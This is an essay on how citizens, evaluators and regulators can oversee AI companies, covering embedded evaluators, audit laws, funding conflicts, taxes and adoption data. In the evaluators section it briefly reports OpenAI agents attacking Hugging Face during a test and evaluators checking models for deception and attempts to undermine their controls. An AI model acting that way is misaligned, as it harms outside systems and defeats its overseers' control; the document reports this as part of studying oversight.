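Citizens, regulators and unions that have the data they need may still lose access to the model they use to analyse it. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool, because SpaceX had bought it. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* states that Elon Musk's companies had broken OpenAI's terms before and that the contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership. The proposed cutoff was 12 November, 76 days later, the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision would mostly affect developers who used Cursor, though they had no part in the dispute.

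OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access past the deadline, and on 2 December it agreed to keep supplying its models to the tool, now called Grok Build, under stricter conditions (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*). SpaceX is a large customer with models of its own. A tenants' union on a $20 subscription would have had much less to offer OpenAI in return for a new contract.

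In September 2026, OpenAI also limited the strongest cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of selected testers, because it judged that the model could do critical damage if misused. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The precaution is sensible, but it means that a group checking journalists' phones for government spyware might need OpenAI's approval to use the best tool.

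OpenAI's two decisions show only that a supplier can end or limit access and that customers may have little say in it. OpenAI was not targeting watchdogs in either case.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators who check AI companies need more access to the companies' models than a public chatbot gives. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators would also have to check the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every agent. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised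 "employee-like access" too.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, says that in negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published because they feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Disclosure is difficult for the companies because the details of how they trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether it is safe.

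Anthropic eventually gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, fairly generous terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though not to customer data or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

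OpenAI's programme, which began in November with four organisations, is more limited. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo has six people there for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no industry standard exists yet and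 that it expects to deepen the relationships.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who notice a problem may now hesitate to mention it to an evaluator.

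Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Because the programme is voluntary, OpenAI could also decline to renew it. Apollo will need OpenAI's consent to stay for a fifth month, whereas a bank can't ask the European Central Bank's inspectors to leave after four. The evaluators do have one useful protection, since OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what it could not examine, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI narrowed Apollo's access, outsiders could at least learn about it, and OpenAI's reputation might suffer.

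### Rights of access in European law

A legal right would make access depend less on the goodwill of the company. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two such rights against online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- Researchers, including some at nonprofits, can get data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and the number of people who shared them.
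- Researchers at universities and similar institutions can apply for internal data. They apply to a national regulator, which decides whether the project is independent, secure and relevant to a serious risk in the EU, such as interference in elections. The platform then has to supply the data or ask the regulator to change the request.

The NYU dispute would have gone differently under this system, because a regulator would have judged Facebook's privacy argument. Article 40 has already influenced the platforms. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) says that the company designed the replacement partly to meet new legal requirements for data sharing. The law makes much the same distinction between academics and newspapers, which may explain why the library admits only the former.

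Enforcement has been slow. The duty to share public data applied to X from August 2023, but the European Commission did not fine the company until December 2025, when it imposed a €120 million penalty, partly for obstructing researchers' access. Twitter had announced the end of free access almost three years earlier, and a doctoral student who relied on it would have had to find another topic. In October 2025 the Commission also reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome. The route to internal data opened only that month. Neither this route nor the duty to share public data helps a union that wants an employer's payroll records, or an American who wants to study an American election.

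Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These powers are a good answer to the problem of consent, because a developer that wants to sell in Europe can't choose its examiner or end the examination. The Commission could appoint the same evaluators who now work under agreements with the companies.

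However, the powers belong to the Commission, so a journalist or campaign group has to persuade it to act. The law mainly covers models that a developer has put on the European market. It is less clear how far the Commission can examine a model that a company uses only internally, and Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise there. Neither law obliges an AI company to keep selling its model to anyone.

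### What open-weight models replace

An open-weight model solves that last problem. Once a union has downloaded the model's parameters, the developer can't switch it off, raise its price or make it refuse requests it used to accept. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A model from four months ago is good enough to search contracts or sort complaints, so losing access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would set most correctors back only slightly. The lag matters more in a contest, such as a lawsuit where the other side uses the newest model, or in a field such as cybersecurity, where a few months can bring large gains.

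The union still needs somewhere to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, or a server with roughly eight of the most powerful AI chips. If renting the server costs $25 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $1,000, which many unions could afford, but running it day and night costs about $18,000 a month. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the world's rented computing power, so a union at an Amazon warehouse might want to rent from a company other than Amazon.

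An open model also doesn't give its users access to company data, such as what Facebook's users are sharing or how much Uber charged a passenger, or give METR evidence about how a closed model behaves inside OpenAI. Having today's model doesn't guarantee access to the next one either, because training a leading model is expensive and the companies that now give theirs away could stop. The union could keep using its copy for years, but if closed models kept improving and no new open ones appeared, the four-month lag would grow to 16 months within a year.

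## Evidence on what happens when the overseen pay for oversight

AI companies currently choose the outside evaluators who examine them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose their pollution auditors in much the same way until an experiment removed that choice for some of them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, factories in Gujarat that were likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to take measurements in three seasons and report to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing the client. Auditors also undercut one another on price. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

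Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They left 240 of them under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
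- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit, and the reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

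The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings are spread), mostly because the dirtiest ones released less into the water. A few extreme readings raise this estimate, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

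The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random. The parts probably depend on each other. A factory could still bribe an auditor who was paid a flat fee if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeating them might not be enough if the auditor still needed the factory's business the next year.

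The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so they did not test a system in which factories pay into it. Such a system might work just as well, because a factory that owes the same fee whatever the auditor finds can't use the fee to reward a lenient report. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state.

The old system had failed despite rules that seemed strict. The regulator certified auditors every two years and could decertify those who filed false reports. Factories had to change audit firms at least every three years, but they still chose the next firm themselves.

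### Credit ratings, drug reviews and bank levies

Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that wants to borrow chooses an agency, such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's, and pays it to grade the bonds. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for the grades instead. Moody's switched to charging borrowers a few years before Standard & Poor's, which followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared bonds that both agencies had rated in that decade and found that Moody's gave higher grades until Standard & Poor's switched, when the difference disappeared. Standard & Poor's raised its grades mainly for bonds that were likely to bring it large fees or were of lower quality.

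More recent research supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared a credit rating agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies disagreed more about a company when the first had more business at stake. Before the financial crisis, Moody's gave its top grade to large numbers of mortgage securities, and it later downgraded 83% of those given that grade in 2006. The fees don't explain all of this, since poor models and falling house prices also contributed. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to such securities. The final law required a study instead, and borrowers still choose the agency.

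The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also takes money from the companies it regulates. Since 1992 drug companies have paid a fee, now more than $4 million, with each major application, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the agency spends on regulating human medicines. But a company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't go to a rival agency for permission to sell in the United States. The president appoints the head of the FDA, with the Senate's consent.

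Drug companies influence the FDA through the terms of the fees they pay. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the companies, such as deciding most standard applications within ten months. The money paid for more reviewers, and patients got useful drugs sooner. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but another study by Carpenter's group in 2012 reached a similar conclusion. If the finding is right, the deadlines that came with the fees made some reviews less careful, although the fees did not buy approval for any particular drug.

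Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gets all its money from levies and other charges on the firms it regulates. The Treasury appoints the authority's board, the authority sets the levies after consulting the firms, and a firm that refuses to pay can lose its permission to do business. A single bank therefore can't punish the authority by withholding money.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the overseer | Who sets the amount | Who can withdraw the money |
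|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old audits | The factory | The factory | The factory and the auditor | The factory |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | A central fund | A random draw | The researchers | Whoever finances the fund |
| Credit ratings | The borrower | The borrower | The borrower and the agency | The borrower |
| US drug reviews | Drug companies and taxpayers | The president and Senate | Congress, after talks with industry | Congress |
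| British financial regulation | Financial firms | The Treasury | The regulator | Parliament |

A compulsory levy protects a regulator less if firms can choose their regulator. The US Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could leave by changing its legal form. Washington Mutual supplied 12–15% of the office's income. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the office from another federal regulator in 2007. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. Other regulators also made mistakes in those years, but few would have lost so much income if one bank had left.

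Payment by the overseen therefore seems to do most harm when the same company can also choose its overseer and replace it.

### Who hires the auditor under AI laws

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The law, SB 315, requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain size. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

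The ban on payment by result is useful, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire someone else next year. Gujarat's auditors faced the same pressure, but they at least measured pollution against limits set by the state. The Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a developer has followed a safety framework it wrote itself. The auditor must see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then removes trade secrets and other sensitive details from the report, explains why, and publishes it.

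Publication may still make these audits more honest than Gujarat's. An auditor who praised a developer shortly before a disaster would lose its reputation in public, while few people read a textile factory's audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. However, there are only a few large AI developers, so an auditor with four clients might lose a quarter of its income if one left over a harsh report.

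An honest report would also have to lead to consequences. The bill caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer it covers. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, could shut a factory down.

The same bill funds the state's own work in a much better way. The agency that runs the scheme estimates its costs and charges each large developer a share. If it needed $5 million a year and split this equally among five developers, each would owe $1 million. If one left, the other four would owe $1.25 million each, so no company could reduce the agency's funding by leaving. Illinois could pay for the audits out of the same charge and let the agency assign the auditors, which would bring the law close to the Gujarat reform.

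Two California bills had a similar weakness, in that developers could choose who assessed them. Both bills changed as they moved through the legislature. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, let developers seek certification from private bodies approved by the state's attorney general. Certification would have helped them defend themselves in lawsuits. If several bodies were approved, a developer could choose the most lenient, although the attorney general could withdraw a body's approval. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. The register could help expose bad auditors, but developers would still choose among those listed.

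### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies are to meet and set standards themselves, though the text also says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

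The companies are therefore free to choose their auditors. The accord does not discuss payment, but presumably each company will pay its own. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents this freedom as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break a public promise. That could give the accord some force, but the promise is so vague that a company could hire a friendly firm for a week and truthfully say it had an outside auditor.

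More precise rules may follow. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials have since met the companies. According to Sputnik International's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state outlet's account of a White House announcement, the companies agreed to set minimum standards for oversight by 31 January 2027. These companies may end up influencing both their auditors and the standards they are audited against, whereas a factory in Gujarat could influence its auditor but not the pollution limit.

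Some auditors want stricter rules for their own trade. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and might gain from rules that exclude competitors. But undercutting did happen in Gujarat, where auditors lowered their prices until they no longer covered the cost of the work.

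Letting the government choose the auditors also has risks, because an administration could send a hostile auditor to a company that had criticised it and a friendly one to a donor. Drawing auditors at random from a qualified list would limit both the company's influence and the government's, though whoever decides which auditors qualify would still have some.

The Gujarat reform would be harder to apply to AI. Dozens of firms could measure smoke in Gujarat, but only a handful of groups can evaluate an advanced model. Those evaluators may also need months to learn how a company works, so they would have to stay for several years. A second team can check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney, but AI evaluations don't always produce a number to check. Two competent evaluators might reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, though a second team could more easily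 check factual claims about the company's procedures.

### Grants and campaign money from the AI industry

AI companies and their foundations also give money to people who might hold them to account. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropists, announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its foundation held about a quarter of the company, worth around $130 billion, and promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI. By the end of that year, the foundation had also awarded $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits, many of them community groups.

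The industry's political money can work against the same goals. Leading the Future, a campaign committee founded in August 2025, reported raising $125 million that year. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife. OpenAI itself did not donate. The committee prefers a single national AI policy to separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more safeguards on AI.

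Comparing the totals would mean little. Leading the Future raised about 12 times as much in one year as the safety research fund announced, but the foundation has promised 200 times what Leading the Future raised. Most of the foundation's money will probably go to causes such as medicine, which may do great good without putting any pressure on an AI company, whereas campaign money can affect who writes the laws.

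Anthropic's donation shows that powerful companies don't always want the same thing. Voters who favour regulation may gain from this disagreement, much as Galbraith expected grocery shoppers to gain when retailers fought manufacturers. But a campaign for regulation that relies on one AI developer may find it hard to support a rule the developer dislikes.

Donations seem to influence what nonprofits say. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2021) studied comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Soon after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. Companies may give to groups that already agree with them, but the timing suggests this is not the whole explanation. A regulator that received both comments might think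 two independent organisations had reached the same view.

A donor could reduce this influence by making a large, irrevocable gift to an organisation it doesn't control. A research group whose grant is about to run out may put off criticising the company that funds it, which a group with enough money for ten years doesn't need to do.

### Whether a state living on AI would resemble an oil state

Taxes are the obvious way to fund oversight from AI wealth without letting the companies choose who gets the money. But the government would then depend on AI companies and, like some oil states, might need its citizens less. *Position* makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are fairly well off by world standards but have little say in who governs them. The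 Gulf states are better examples of people living comfortably with little power, which is also possible in a rich AI economy.

It is less clear whether oil caused this. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that they did not generally become less democratic as oil income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits away from foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on how much of the money reaches rulers directly.

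Brazilian towns allow a closer comparison because they share a constitution. Lucie Gadenne (2017) found that when towns collected more tax from their own residents, they built more and better schools. Extra money from the federal government had no such effect. Residents may pay closer attention to how towns spend local taxes, or towns that worked to improve tax collection may also have been better run in other ways.

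Norway shows that oil money need not make a government unaccountable. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves the state's oil income in a fund worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per person. The government's own rule is to spend only about 3% of the fund a year on average, and parliament decides how. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. Its government still relies on ordinary taxes for most of its budget, and most adults work. Many countries would also start with elections and courts if they grew rich from AI. But if AI also did most of the work, their governments would no longer depend on workers and taxpayers the way Norway's still does.

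### Token taxes and public funds

*Position* uses a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of the economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and software, and ε measures how strongly people respond to taxes on work. If ε is 1 and capital's share rises from 40% to 80%, the maximum revenue falls from 37.5% of the economy to 16.7%. The government could still collect as much money as before if the economy grew to 2.25 times its size, but it would need other taxes to collect the same share of the economy.

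The paper proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. AI companies often charge by the token, and with a 10% tax, a company that billed $20 for tokens would owe the government $2. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the model, so even a poor country without data centres could collect it. This is an advantage over taxing profits, which multinational companies can shift to countries with low taxes.

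A company could report fewer tokens than it sold. The paper therefore proposes that the cloud firms that run the models check the count. If that failed, a standard rate based on average use would apply, with a closer inspection of the model as the last resort. But some AI companies run their own data centres, and some cloud firms own shares in the AI companies they serve. The paper would apply the same duties to a company that both develops and runs a model, so that company would check its own tax bill unless the government sent someone to repeat the count.

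The tax would also cover only final consumers. A tenant who pays for a chatbot to write to her landlord would bear some of it, while a property company that uses AI to manage its flats would be exempt. Economists often favour such exemptions because taxing what firms buy can distort production. But *Position* also presents the tax as a way to stop the tax system from favouring software over workers, and an employer who replaces clerks with exempt software would still avoid payroll taxes.

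Even a well-designed token tax would not make the government need its citizens again. A law might secure the revenue, but a later government could spend it on surveillance instead of courts.

Paying some of the money directly to citizens would give them a reason to defend their share. Alaska has done this since 1982 with a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor cut that year's payment from about $2,000 per person to about $1,000. Critics sued, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the money each year, even though the law sets a formula for the payment. The next governor won office in 2018 promising full payments, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the formula amount.

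## Surveys and spending figures on who gains faster

A government could tax AI to buy every tenant an AI agent, but a large landlord might then run a thousand better ones. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to agents, their quality, and the number each person can run.

Having an agent takes more than a subscription. A tenant may have only a free chatbot that can't log in to the tribunal's website, or she may not know how to instruct an agent. An agent's quality includes its speed, reliability and access to other software as well as its intelligence. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that suppliers charged between $0.01 and $150 to process a million tokens of input, though the most expensive model is not 15,000 times better than the cheapest.

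The value of having many agents depends on the job. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of finding the court ruling that would win a case. Ten agents working independently have a 65% chance and 50 have a 99.5% chance, so a landlord with 1,000 agents gains almost nothing from the other 950. If the agents are copies that overlook the same rulings, extra ones help even less. But if the landlord has 1,000 flats and assigns one agent to each tenancy, the thousandth agent is as useful as the first. Having many agents therefore matters most to organisations that deal with many people separately.

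Sharp and colleagues also expect people with few other sources of help to rely most on their AI agents. An outage would then hurt a tenant with little other help more than a landlord who also employs a lawyer.

### What the adoption surveys count

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows how much the wording matters. In September 2025 about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said they used AI in "producing goods or services". The bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 about 30% said yes. Some of these firms had probably just started using AI, but the broader question must explain much of the jump. In October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey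 because of an executive order.

Other surveys differ in their respondents and questions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its small-business programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). *The state of AI in 2026*, written for the consultancy McKinsey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), asked whether organisations were "scaling" AI agents, meaning they had moved beyond experiments and pilots.

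| Who | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms with 250 or more employees | Any use in the past two weeks | 40.7% |
| US firms with 1–4 employees | Any use in the past two weeks | 23.3% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use, according to executives | 69% |
| Graduates of the Goldman Sachs programme | Any use | 86% |
| Organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Scaling AI agents | 40% |
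| Smaller organisations | Scaling AI agents | 22% |

The figures of 23.3% and 86% both describe small American businesses. The 86% comes from owners who have taken a business course and are probably keener on new tools than most, so it is weak evidence about the average small business. Large and small firms can be compared only within the same survey.

In the Census data, small firms fell behind at first. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 only among firms with 20 or more employees. Small firms then seem to have increased their use too. The national rate was 19.8% in early May, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that it reached 24.6% in early October. Most American firms have fewer than 20 employees, so the national rate could hardly have risen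 that much without them.

The McKinsey survey suggests a widening gap in more advanced use. The share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at about 22%. "Smaller" here includes companies with revenue of $900 million, which have little in common with a tenants' group. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that, in the Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, 73% of those using AI pay nothing or less than $100 a month and 18% use agents.

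Counting firms also understates how many workers have an employer that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers. More than half of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

Public agencies publish lists of their AI systems. The Government Accountability Office found that 11 US federal agencies listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. But a chatbot for 50,000 officials and a program that one scientist uses to count seals can each be a single entry. The lists show that agencies are doing more with AI, but not whether they are ahead of the companies they regulate.

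The evidence on charities and unions is thinner. In the 2025 Charity Digital Skills Report, 76% of the British charities that responded used AI, up from 61% a year earlier, but charities interested in technology are probably more likely to respond. McKinsey puts governments and charities into one category with about 80 respondents, so if 20% of them gave an answer, the true figure could easily be 11% or 29%. It has no separate category for unions.

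Individuals have taken up AI quickly. By November 2025, half of American adults used generative AI outside work, up from 36% in August 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Most of this use has nothing to do with checking anyone's power. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini ask for help dealing with government. That may still be millions of requests, but not every chatbot user should be counted as a better-equipped citizen.

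### Whether employers need fewer people yet

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. On average, they expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three.

In the 2025 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% said it had contributed to a decline, though 39% expected one in the year ahead. Among the small businesses using AI in the Goldman Sachs survey, 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added some.

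If these answers are right, most workers still have much of the leverage they had before ChatGPT. But headcount figures don't capture firms that have so far used automation only as a threat in pay talks.

### Data-centre spending and oversight budgets

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies that study advanced AI, has a budget of about £66 million a year. The companies' investment was more than 4,000 times that. The European Commission's AI Office had just over 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on promoting AI rather than policing it. METR, the nonprofit that now has evaluators inside Anthropic, announced $17 million from donors in 2024.

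Some public funding for AI safety is combined with money from AI companies. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announces more than £27 million for the institute's Alignment Project, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project funds outside research and is separate from the institute's own budget, so OpenAI is not paying for the institute's tests of OpenAI's models.

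These figures show how large the industry is, but a ratio of 4,000 to one doesn't mean the companies are 4,000 times as powerful. Most of the investment buys computers that serve paying customers, including some unions and regulators. An evaluator can test a model without building one. If the four companies cancelled half their data centres, the ratio would halve, but the institute would be no better at finding dangerous behaviour.

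The budgets also do not reflect legal powers. The institute tests models in collaboration with the companies and cannot forbid a release. The AI Office uses the Commission's powers to inspect and fine developers, so it could have far more leverage than the institute even with a smaller budget.

The companies' wealth matters more where both sides compete for the same thing. A researcher who can test advanced models may be able to earn several times as much at an AI company as in government. Companies could also afford a long fight over a new law, since 0.1% of the four companies' 2025 investment would be $400 million, more than four times the institute's annual budget.

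### Falling prices and rising costs at the top

Changes in the price of AI can help small and large users at the same time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to run models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

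Suppose the best model can analyse a lease for $100 today. If an analysis of that quality becomes seven times cheaper in a year, it will cost about $14. If the cost of using the best model rises fivefold over the same year, its better analysis will cost $500. A tenants' group with $100 could then buy seven analyses as good as today's best, but could not afford one from the new best model.

As with the lag of open-weight models, this matters little for a complaint letter but more in a lawsuit or a negotiation.

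The benefit of spending more also depends on the subject. On the science questions, top scores improved 48% faster than scores at a constant cost. In programming and mathematics, they improved only 12–14% faster. A rich user's advantage may therefore be modest in some kinds of work. The evidence on top scores is thin, however, because Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-setting models for each test.

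Newer figures suggest a slower fall in prices. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates that list prices per token, adjusted for model quality, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. Prices did not fall in the last six months of that period. The estimates differ so much partly because Zhu covers models of every quality, while Gundlach and colleagues concentrate on those that offered the best value. Zhu could not establish whether the cost of a completed task had fallen. He cites another study that found it had fallen thirteenfold each year since 2023, but he could not test that finding with his data.

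Almost all the fall Zhu found came from new models that were better than old ones at a similar price. The price of any given model fell by only about 7% a year. A charity that set up its software in 2024 and never changed the model would have missed most of the benefit, whereas a company with an IT department can switch when a better model appears. Large customers can also negotiate discounts that don't appear in list prices.

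Even so, cost limits how much AI some large companies use. About one in five respondents to the McKinsey survey said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and the share was similar in large and small organisations.

### Whether AI helps weaker or stronger users more

The best-known evidence that AI helps the less skilled comes from a call centre. In 2020 and 2021 a software company gradually gave its customer-support staff an AI system that suggested replies. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond compared the work of more than 5,000 staff before and after they got the system, and found that staff solved about 15% more problems an hour with it. New and less skilled staff improved most. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. The system was trained on past conversations, so its suggestions probably passed on to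 beginners what the best staff already knew.

A trial in Kenya had a different result. Nicholas Otis and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners and gave a random selection of them a WhatsApp adviser that used GPT-4. On average, the adviser made no difference. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by roughly 15–20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those who were struggling did about 8–10% worse.

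The tasks may explain the difference. The call-centre system suggested answers to questions customers had already asked. A shopkeeper had to decide what to ask and then judge whether advice to cut prices suited her shop. A tenant who needs a letter about her heating is more like the call-centre worker, while a union planning a campaign is more like the shopkeeper.

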